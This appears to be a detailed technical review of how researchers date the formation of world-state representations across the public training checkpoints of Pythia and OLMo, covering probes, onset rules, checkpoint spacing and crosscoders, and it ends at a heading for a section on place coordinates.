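# World-State Representations Across the Public Training Checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

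## What Pythia and OLMo release, and what counts as a world-state representation

Pythia and OLMo are families of large language models whose developers publish each model's training text and a series of checkpoints along with the finished model. Checkpoints are copies of the model's weights from successive points in training, and researchers can load and run any of them like a finished model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also a non-profit, has released several generations of OLMo since 2024. Some researchers have used these releases to find out when a model trained on web text comes to represent the state of the world, such as where a city is, what year it is, or which character in a story has the key.

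### How a language model trains

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities with its weights, also called parameters, a large set of numbers that start out random. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log p over the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A training step is one adjustment of the weights on one batch.

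Nothing in this procedure refers to cities or dates. If a model has information about where Lyon is, it learned that from text, presumably because the information helps predict what people write after "Lyon".

To compute the probabilities from the text, the model produces a hidden state for each token at each layer. A hidden state is a vector, or list of numbers. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state, while the largest has 36 layers and 5,120 numbers. Because a checkpoint preserves the weights exactly, a researcher can run the same sentence through the model with its weights from step 1,000 and from step 100,000 and compare the hidden states.

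### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built models for research on training and put consistency across models ahead of performance. They trained 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One set trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card describes as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and code. The other set trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

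Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between the 160M and 12B models at step 5,000 cannot be due to one having trained on a document that the other had not. However, the models differ in peak learning rate as well as size. This rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. The names also somewhat overstate the size of the small models. About 51 million of the 70M model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which leaves 19 million for everything in between. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the count that excludes these tables.

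Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first is step 0, the random weights before training. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then there is one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the finished model. The early checkpoints matter because much can change in a model's first few hundred steps, and checkpoints only every 1,000 steps would not show when those changes happened.

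All 16 models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion, so the standard models stopped a little short of one complete pass. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes. Simple division puts the start of their second pass shortly before step 99,000. Any improvement in these models after that point may be partly due to repetition.

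EleutherAI also provides a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. With it, researchers can count how often a city's name occurred before a given checkpoint, or retrain a model on altered text. Biderman and colleagues retrained models over the last 7% or the last 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models' scores on a gender-bias test fell. By retraining this way, researchers can show that a feature of the text causes a feature of the model, which they cannot do by only observing checkpoints. Each of the 16 models comes from a single run on a single corpus, although EleutherAI later trained nine more random seeds at each of five small sizes, according to its *pythia-160m-seed1* model card.

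### OLMo, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

Ai2 wanted the OLMo models to be competitive as well as useful for research, so they are larger on average than the Pythia models, are trained on far more text, and change in design from one generation to the next.

The first generation of OLMo had models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The paper that introduced it, *OLMo* (2024), lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, the training corpus (Dolma), and tools for inspecting which data a model was trained on at each step. According to Ai2's *OLMo 7B 0424 hf* model card, the 1B model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, the 7B model on 2.5 trillion, and a "twin" of the 7B model on 2 trillion.

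OLMo 2 comes in four sizes (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B), each pretrained in two stages. Stage 1 uses mostly web text. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists 4 trillion stage-1 tokens for the 1B and 7B models, 5 trillion for the 13B and 6 trillion for the 32B. The underlying mix holds 3.9 trillion tokens, so the 1B and 7B models went through it about once and the 32B model about one and a half times. Stage 2 is much shorter and uses a curated mix, about half high-quality web pages and the rest academic writing, questions and answers, instructions and mathematics. For the 7B model, a stage-2 run covers 50 billion tokens, a little over 1% of its stage-1 total. The learning-rate schedule also changes between the stages, so a jump in a measurement at the boundary could come from the new text or the new schedule.

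The published 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models are averages of several stage-2 runs, so their final weights do not lie on the training curve of any single run. For the 7B model, Ai2 started three runs from the last stage-1 checkpoint, each on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights, a technique called "souping". For the 13B and 32B models, it averaged four runs, three on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Ai2 also made three runs for the 1B model, but treated two as exploratory and published the third without averaging. The 1B model is therefore the simplest OLMo 2 model to follow from start to finish, because its final weights are the end of a continuous training history.

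Checkpoint spacing is less regular in OLMo 2 than in Pythia. In its *OLMo* code repository, Ai2 promises a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported in *Stage clarifications* that the list for the 7B model had extra checkpoints at steps such as 150, 600 and 850 but none at steps 100,000, 174,000 and several others. Aman Rangapur of Ai2 replied that no strict 1,000-step rule applies.

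The official release for the 1B model is even sparser early in training, with checkpoints only at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, about 21 billion tokens apart. Ai2 has since released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a separate set with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, or roughly 78 billion tokens. These checkpoints come from a later run that Ai2 started from the official step-0 weights. Because large training runs are not perfectly repeatable, the two runs diverge, so a researcher who combines their checkpoints should first check that they agree at the shared steps.

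*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, 7B and 32B, trained in three stages. Pretraining covers 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. A "midtraining" stage follows, with 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics, question answering, and some instruction data and reasoning traces. The last stage uses 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) to train the model to handle long documents. Ai2 releases all the intermediate checkpoints. For the 32B model, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, so its checkpoints also don't form a single sequence. The two sizes are not a controlled pair in Pythia's sense, because they differ in batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training as well as in parameters.

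In March 2026, Ai2 changed the line's architecture with Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that combines the usual attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token (Ai2, 2026). On 30 November it released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints in total. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the suite as an update of Pythia's approach and notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so findings about Pythia or OLMo 2 may not carry over to it.

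### Converting steps to tokens

Papers usually report timing in steps, and a step is a different amount of text in different suites.

| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per step | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B, two models each | 300 billion | 2.1 million | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 2 to 3 trillion | about 4 million (7B) | every 1,000 steps |
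| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 to 6 trillion, then stage 2 | 2.1 million (1B), 4.2 million (7B), 8.4 million (13B) | nominally every 1,000 steps, with extras and gaps |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.5 to 5.9 trillion, then two short stages | about 4 million (7B), 8 million (32B) | all intermediate checkpoints |

At the same step number, OLMo 2 7B has trained on about twice as many tokens as a Pythia model. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens. Ai2 reports that stage 1 of OLMo 2 7B ended at step 928,646, after 3,896 billion tokens. That is about 4.2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 4.2 billion tokens.

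Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 7B* lists that checkpoint as "step1000-tokens5B" because the token counts in checkpoint names are rounded up to the next billion. The rounding is harmless late in training but misleading early on, when step 150 is labeled 1B but corresponds to about 0.6 billion tokens. Multiplying the step number by the number of tokens per step is safer than relying on the label.

The same step number can also represent different fractions of two models' training. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training and 0.1% of the way through stage 1 of OLMo 2 7B's. OLMo 2 7B reaches 300 billion tokens, the length of Pythia's entire training run, at step 71,500, less than 8% of the way through stage 1. A representation that forms late in Pythia's training could therefore form early in OLMo 2's after the same number of tokens.

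Pythia and OLMo use different tokenizers, so a billion tokens is not exactly the same amount of text in each. EleutherAI also retrained Pythia after a first release in which the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens. In papers that used those older models, a step number represents twice as much text as it does in the current suite.

### Three kinds of world state

A world-state representation is information in a model's hidden states about how things are in the real world or in a situation that a text describes. The term covers quite different cases, which require a model to learn different things during training.

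Some world states are lasting facts, such as where Lyon is. Thousands of documents contain evidence of Lyon's location, which didn't change between one document and the next. A model can store this fact in its weights, and the hidden state at the word "Lyon" can then encode information about latitude and longitude even if the prompt contains no other word.

The current year also has to come from the weights when the prompt gives no date, but the training text was written over many years, and each document that states the current year was right only at the time. The model therefore has to produce one answer from conflicting evidence. It is also unclear which year would be correct, since people use a model after its training text ends.

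Other situations exist only in the text at hand. If a story puts a key in a drawer and Anna later moves it to a box, the model can't have learned the key's location during training. It has to compute the location from the text, using a procedure stored in its weights. Keeping track of which property or object goes with which person or thing is called binding, and updating such facts as the text changes them is called entity tracking.

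There is no reason to expect a model to learn facts and procedures at the same point in training. Learning a fact might depend mainly on how often the text mentions it, while learning a procedure might depend on the model combining several components that are useless on their own.

### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

The most common way to look for a world state is a linear probe, a simple regression or classifier that tries to read a property off the hidden states. To probe for latitude, a researcher feeds the model a few thousand place names and records the hidden state at the last token of each name, at one chosen layer. Call the hidden state of place i hᵢ and its true latitude yᵢ. The probe predicts latitude as w·hᵢ + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant. Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

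Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over a training portion of the places. The first term is the squared error. The second, whose strength λ the researcher sets, penalises large weights. It is there because a hidden state may contain thousands of numbers. With as many numbers as places, an unpenalised regression can usually fit any set of latitudes perfectly, including random ones. If H is the matrix whose rows are the hidden states and y the vector of latitudes, both with their means subtracted, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

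The researcher then scores the probe on places that it was not fitted to, usually by

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean latitude. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. On held-out places it can be negative. High values are less impressive than they may sound. Suppose the latitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. A probe with an R² of 0.75 then has a typical error of 20 × √0.25 = 10 degrees, about 1,100 kilometres, which is enough to put Lyon in Algeria. For properties that come in categories, such as which of four boxes holds the key, the probe is a linear classifier, and the score is its accuracy compared with chance.

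A high probe score shows that a simple function can extract the information from the hidden states. It does not show that the model uses the information, or that training put it there, since the wording of the input may already reveal the answer. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it could be at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear function can read.

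An intervention tests whether the model uses a supposed representation. The researcher changes a hidden state partway through a run and checks whether the output changes as the representation would predict. One can, for example, shift the hidden state along the probe's direction w or replace it with the hidden state from a different sentence. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a well-known case from 2017, in which researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

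A successful edit shows that something in the altered part of the hidden state affects the output, at least on the prompts in the experiment. But a large edit can push the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use, and its response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. A failed edit is hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues note, a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so an edit at one of them may have little effect.

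Behavioural tests measure a model's outputs without examining its hidden states. One such test gives the model "Anna put the key in the box. The key is in the" and checks whether "box" gets more probability than "drawer". This directly shows whether the model can answer, but not how it does so. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe moves perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, yet contains nothing anyone would call a model of the game.

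A small or early model may fail a behavioural test because of the question's format, even when it has the information. When Ettinger and colleagues used small models to choose training data for OLMo 3, the models scored no better than chance on many tests, and small differences between them were lost in noise. They instead measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, using the answer's negative log-likelihood divided by its length in bytes. This measure can improve gradually for a long time before the model first gets the answer right. Two studies of the same checkpoints can therefore report that the same ability appears at different points in training if they use different measures.

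### What a "world model" is, and which part of it a probe tests

Researchers often describe results of this kind as evidence that a language model has a "world model", but they mean different things by the term. Li and colleagues offer a testable definition that covers only whether a network represents the current state of the world, not whether it can simulate what would happen next.

Their definition starts with a world W and a process α that turns the world into input X. For a language model, α is people writing things down and X is text. The network turns X into hidden states Z by a function f₁, and turns Z into an output Y by a function f₂. Now let M be some simplified picture of the world, such as the latitude and longitude of every city. The hidden states contain M as a world model if there are two functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

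φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

The definition requires two routes from the world to the simplified picture to give the same result. One route looks Lyon up on a map (φ₁). In the other, somebody writes "Lyon" (α), the network runs as far as the hidden state (f₁), and g reads off the coordinates. Both φ₁ and g must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could work out the coordinates by itself. In practice the two routes agree only approximately, which Li and colleagues accept as evidence of a world model that explains part of what the network does.

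A linear probe serves as g, and a good score on held-out data shows only that the equation roughly holds. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases, and each requires a different experiment.

A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could have read M directly from the input. This test is hard to pass because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of many things, including geography. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that language models represent places and dates linearly, but Li and colleagues think, for this reason, that it would take more work to show that the models had learned a world model. The relevant comparison is a probe on something simpler than the network, such as static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Li and colleagues also suggest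 replacing the network's function with a random one for comparison. Pythia's step-0 checkpoint can serve this purpose because it has the same architecture as the finished model but is untrained.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read M from the output. This condition excludes cases where the task itself forces the representation. For example, if the prompt is "The current year is", the next token is the year, so a probe that finds the year in the final hidden state reveals little that the output does not. Elsewhere in the field, "emergent" often refers to sudden appearance during training, but it does not have that meaning here.

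A world model is "causal" if it predicts some aspect of what the network outputs, and only an intervention can show this. Li and colleagues call it causally complete if it determines the output entirely, which they think is possible for small networks on artificial tasks but unlikely for a general language model. They also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs. Their example is an earlier study of a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Probes could read the resulting state from the model's hidden states with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect, and nobody had shown that the representation played any role when the model processed other kinds of text. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

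## What it means to say that a representation formed at a given step

Running a probe or a behavioural test on every checkpoint produces a series of scores. To say that a representation "formed at step 1,000", a researcher must decide which change in those scores counts as forming. Studies of Pythia and OLMo use different definitions, which can change the answer by thousands of steps.

### Four events that "formed" can mean

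The word can refer to any of these events:

- A probe first scores better than chance.
- The probe's score levels off.
- An intervention on the representation first changes the model's output.
- The model first gives the right answer.

A probe may be able to read a feature from a model's hidden states at an earlier checkpoint than the one where the model's answers reflect it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe's score with the model's own answers on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the last hidden state could tell whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model preferred the right verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000 both scores were 100%.

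Part of the explanation is how the model converts its last hidden state into an answer. It gives each token v the score h·w_v, where h is the hidden state and w_v is the token's output embedding, a vector of weights. He and colleagues call the full set of output embeddings the readout. The model's choice between "are" and "is" depends only on how h aligns with the difference between their output embeddings, whereas a probe can use whichever direction best separates singular from plural. The output embeddings also start out random and have to be learned, so early in training the hidden state can contain information that the model cannot yet turn into an answer.

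To test this, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They probed the hidden states for how common the next token is. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap between the probe and the model's own predictions. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fourfold rates and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were nearly equal, so the readout's learning rate can change when a model's predictions catch up with its hidden states while hardly affecting the final loss. They ran each setting only once, and the readout held about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

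In some tasks, the probe is still more accurate than the model's own answers at the end of training. For example, the right verb after "The author that admires the senators" is "likes". On such prompts in the finished Pythia-6.9B, the probe was right 100% of the time and the model only 75%. In other tasks, such as choosing between "herself" and "himself", there was little gap to begin with, and the probe and the model's answers improved together.

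Chance can also be a misleading baseline. One task is to identify who receives an object in a short story about two people, and a probe for the answer scored 92% on the untrained Pythia-6.9B. Random weights still pass on some information about the words and their order, so the step-0 checkpoint is a better baseline than chance.

### How the dating rule changes the date

Even for one probe and one event, the formation step depends on the rule used to pick it. The scores below, which could come from a probe for latitude, are invented to illustrate this.

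| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² (invented) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

If R² must reach a fixed threshold of 0.5, the onset is step 8,000. If it must reach half of its final value, which is 0.35, the onset is step 4,000. If the onset is the end of the interval with the largest gain, it is step 2,000, since R² rises by 0.22 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and by less in every other interval. In Pythia, these steps would correspond to about 17, 8 and 4 billion tokens.

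Each rule has a weakness. A fixed threshold is arbitrary (lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would move the onset to step 2,000), and a small model may never reach it. The half-of-final-value rule depends on later training. If this invented run had ended at step 4,000, the final score would have been 0.42 and the onset would have been step 2,000, even though nothing before step 4,000 would have changed. The steepest-gain rule is sensitive to noise, and it picks an onset even when the curve rises steadily and has no natural one.

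The choice of threshold has a large effect in real data too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues determined when ten models learned each of 91 small tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital. They compared the learning order between models with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learned the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 36 pairs of models, fixed accuracy thresholds gave average correlations of 0.86 and 0.79. When the threshold was instead a fraction of each model's own best score, the averages fell to 0.53 and 0.50.

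Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model's best score is low, so the model can reach half of it without being able to do the task. That is a reasonable argument for using fixed thresholds to measure what a model can do. It is less persuasive for a probe's R², because there is no obvious score at which a model counts as representing latitude.

The measured onset of a representation can also depend on how the examples are split into training and test sets. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps, and defined onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy averaged over all 16 layers reached 0.70. One probe had to distinguish sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. Across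 four random splits of these sentences, using the same model checkpoints, the onset was step 4,000 twice and step 7,000 twice.

Four such probes reached the threshold in this order: openly moral words (step 1,000), positive or negative adjectives (step 2,000), moral meaning from context (step 5,000 on average) and grammatical word order and agreement (step 6,000). This order may reflect how easy each dataset was rather than the order in which the model learned the four things. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how well a classifier could separate each set of sentences using only the words they contained, without a language model. Its accuracies fell in the same order, at 0.86, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.59. The same could happen in a comparison of, say, places and dates, if the names in one dataset are more revealing than those in the other.

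### A published onset rule and its controls

He et al. state their onset rule in full, which makes it a useful example. They applied it to the output embeddings of Pythia-160M, rather than its hidden states, to find when the vectors for similar words resemble each other enough for a probe to identify the group.

The groups came from WordNet, a dictionary database that sorts words into broad categories such as animals. For each of 35 categories, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two thirds of the vocabulary to separate the category's words from all other tokens, and tested it on the remaining third. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of category members it accepts and the share of other tokens it rejects. A classifier that rejects every token therefore scores 0.5, the same as chance, however small the category is.

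If a₀ is the balanced accuracy at step 0, a category's onset is the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy is at least

max(0.55, a₀ + 0.05)

at that checkpoint and the next two. The second term means that a category gets no credit for what a classifier can already do with random vectors. Requiring three checkpoints in a row excludes most lucky results.

All 35 onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000 (0.3 to 2.1 billion tokens), 19 of them at step 256. The steepest-gain rule agrees closely here, since 33 of the 35 categories had their largest gain in the same interval. Median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 in the finished model. A threshold near 0.55 is therefore low, and it dates the first of the four events, when a probe begins to beat its baseline, not when the categories are fully formed. In Pythia-1B, the onsets ranged from step 128 to step 2,000, with a median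 of 512.

A classifier could also succeed without any information about meaning. Names of people, for example, tend to start with a capital letter. He and colleagues ran several controls for this on Pythia-160M:

- They trained a classifier only on surface properties of each token, such as its frequency, length and capitalisation. The median accuracy of the embedding probes was above this baseline from step 512 onward.
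- They replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on these properties, and separately shuffled the labels among similar tokens. By step 512, 33 of the 35 real categories beat the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did.
- They kept variants of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog", on the same side of the split between training and test tokens. The final median fell to 0.841, and 34 categories still had an onset by step 1,000.

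The category that failed the last test, nouns for relations, had only 24 tokens from 14 words. It stayed at exactly chance throughout, so its earlier success had come from variants of the same word appearing on both sides.

The surface-property baseline is the most important of these for dating. More than half of the onsets are at step 256, before the typical category had overtaken that baseline. For those categories, the rule may have detected frequency or capitalisation first and meaning slightly later. Step 512 is a safer date for most of them, although the difference is only about half a billion tokens.

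WordNet divides its entries into 45 files, and He and colleagues name the ten they left out for having too few usable tokens. The files for nouns of location and nouns of time are not on that list, so both must be among the 35 categories they kept. He and colleagues give no separate figures for these two, but every category had an onset by step 1,000. This shows only that Pythia-160M's output embeddings had begun to group place words with other place words and time words with other time words. A model can group place words without any information about which place is north of which, and it can group "Tuesday" with other time words without any information about what year it is.

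### What changes after accuracy levels off

Dating the second event, when a probe's score levels off, assumes that the representation has stopped changing by then. A yes-or-no probe is poorly suited to showing this, because once it gets nearly every test item right, its accuracy cannot rise much further, even if the two groups of hidden states keep moving apart.

Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, called fragility, to detect such changes. It applies the same trained probe to hidden states with random noise added, and asks how much noise it takes to break the probe. For layer ℓ, the critical noise is

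σ*_ℓ = min { σ in S : A(h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here h_ℓ stands for the hidden states at that layer, A for the probe's accuracy on test items, and ε for random noise of typical size σ in every coordinate. S is a fixed list of noise levels, which are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 in the main experiment. A representation with a low critical noise is fragile.

The main results for OLMo 2 1B come from 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", averaged over all layers:

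| Step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 |

After step 4,000, critical noise falls by about three quarters, so the representation seems at first to become much more fragile. Accuracy, the usual measure, barely changes over the same period.

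Most of that fall, however, comes from a change of scale. The same amount of noise does more damage to a hidden state when its values are small. In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size of these values grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to the same typical size and retrained the probes, critical noise was almost flat (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000).

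Reblitz-Richardson says the scale problem affects comparisons between layers, and considers it safe to compare one layer across checkpoints. The flat result suggests that this isn't safe, because rescaling could only remove a trend over time if the scale itself changed over time. The rescaled measure is therefore the one to use for studies of training, and in this case it shows little change that accuracy had missed.

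The better evidence for fragility comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained the step-1,000 checkpoint further on fables, on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text unrelated to morality. Probe accuracy afterward was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases. The model trained on bare statements had the lowest critical noise even after correction for scale, at 1.37, compared with 1.75 for fables and 1.87 for the unrelated text. The difference between bare statements and fables is barely distinguishable from zero, and each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run.

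None of these probes concerned places or dates. Saturation should be less of a problem for those, because a probe for latitude, for example, predicts a number, and its R² can keep rising as long as its errors shrink.

### How checkpoint spacing limits dating

No rule can date an onset more precisely than the spacing between checkpoints. If a score is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the onset could be anywhere in between. Papers usually report the later checkpoint as the onset. In the invented example, a researcher without the step-2,000 checkpoint would have put the steepest gain at step 4,000.

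Pythia's doubling schedule can locate any onset that occurs before step 512 to within a factor of two, but studies often use only some of the checkpoints. He and colleagues used 32 of the 154, and only four of those lie between steps 128 and 1,000, so their 35 onsets could take only four values in that range. The period in which Pythia-6.9B had information about the subject of a sentence but could not choose the verb spans a single gap in their schedule, between steps 512 and 1,000, so their checkpoints cannot show how long it lasted within that gap.

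Liu and colleagues sampled training much more coarsely because they needed comparable checkpoints from several model families. Their ten models are four sizes of Pythia, three of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 7B, and two 7B models from LLM360, another project that releases checkpoints. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. They describe the spacing as roughly one every 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. In Pythia, 20 billion tokens is about 9,500 steps, and EleutherAI released 20 checkpoints from the first 9,500 steps. All of the word-category onsets in Pythia-160M would fall within the first ninth of a single 20-billion-token gap.

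At this resolution, Liu and colleagues can compare the order in which models learn skills over hundreds of billions of tokens. They proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that models learn skills in a stable order, with combined skills learned after their parts. With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, the average rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64, between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M. The order is also similar across families trained on different text. For example, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-12B have a correlation of 0.84.

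Models learned to copy first, then to do simple string operations, find facts in a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to, then to handle logic and simple world knowledge such as capitals, and finally to do multi-step arithmetic. Two of these groups resemble the kinds of world state in this report. Models could say who received the apples in a short passage before they could reliably name capitals, but this does not show that they track changing situations before they learn lasting facts. The passage contains the name of the person who received the apples, so a model that is good at copying has an advantage.

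The evidence that combined skills follow their parts is weaker. One combined task, for example, is to translate a word and put the translation in capitals. The combined task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three. Ties count as successes, even though the model may have learned the combined task first. When checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, two tasks learned 10 billion tokens apart can first appear at the same checkpoint.

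Researchers can get finer spacing by repeating part of the training and saving more checkpoints, as they have done for the first 1,000 steps of OLMo 2. For the official releases, the most accurate way to report an onset is as the interval between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first one above it.

### Tracking features without choosing labels in advance

Probes can show when a model came to represent a property only if a researcher thought to label that property. To look for structure without labels, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a hidden state into a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable, which researchers identify by reading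 the texts that activate it.

Following a feature through training is harder, because autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce unrelated lists of features. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on the finished Pythia-12B and applying it to 25 checkpoints. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions in subjects from physics to law. Another language model labeled each feature, and they kept only the features whose labels also fit new questions.

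Fewer than 3% of these features were active at any checkpoint in the first 1,000 steps. The share rose 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell 32 points by step 30,000, rose 56 points by step 40,000, and ended above 99%. No history, biology or chemistry features were active until about step 10,000, but some physics and mathematics features were active from the start.

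Pythia-12B may have learned the subjects before these dates. The autoencoder has only the finished model's directions, so it would miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint encoded along a different direction. Using those directions also makes the result above 99% at the end almost guaranteed. The drop before step 30,000 is easier to explain as a reorganisation of the hidden states, one of the explanations that Sawmya and colleagues suggest, than as the model losing a third of its concepts and then regaining them.

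A crosscoder solves the matching problem by learning one list of features for several checkpoints together. Let x_c be the hidden state that checkpoint c produces for a given token. The crosscoder computes a shared list f and reconstructs every checkpoint's hidden state from it:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b), x̂_c = D_c f + d_c.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices E_c and D_c and constants d_c, so a feature's direction and strength can change during training while its place in the list stays the same.

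Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to date the third event, when a representation begins to affect the output. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of that effect by the sum of its sizes over all the checkpoints compared, which gave each checkpoint a share. A feature with shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 at three checkpoints affects that preference almost only at the last.

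In Pythia-1B, accuracy at choosing the verb rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000. Early on, many of the important features responded to particular fragments of words, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, the important features included one for plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then changed little, but the features behind it continued to change. One that responds to prepositions had the shares just given at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The first-generation OLMo 1B had shifts at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens, and its hidden states continued to change up to 3 trillion. This is better evidence than fragility that a model can change while its score stays level, although Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of carrying out each intervention. They also used only three checkpoints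 per comparison, so they can only place the preposition feature's gain in influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens.

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to output embeddings at 32 checkpoints. In three sizes of Pythia, the features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. In OLMo 2 7B, they changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, at about 38 to 118 billion tokens, though this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The two periods are more than thirty times apart in tokens but similar as a share of training, at about 1% in Pythia and 1% to 3% of stage 1 in OLMo 2.

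The choice of checkpoints also affected which features the crosscoder found. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early in training and then faded. When He and colleagues fitted a new crosscoder to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of features followed this pattern. Very few features in OLMo 2 7B follow it either, which may be because their checkpoints for that model start at step 150.

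## Where places are: coordinates in the hidden states of Pythia

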